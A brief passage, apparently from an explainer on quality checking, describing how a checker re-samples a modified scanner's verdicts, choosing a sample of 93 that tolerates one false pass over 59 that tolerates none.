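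Finally, the checker draws a fresh random sample from a new list of verdicts, using the same method as before. The new results shouldn't be added to the 90 old ones, which came from the scanner before it was changed. With the screenshots gone, the remaining errors should be rarer and harder to find, so a sample of 93 that allows one false pass is a more sensible choice than a sample of 59 that allows none. If the new sample contains two false passes, the company has to look for their cause before it publishes the next report.
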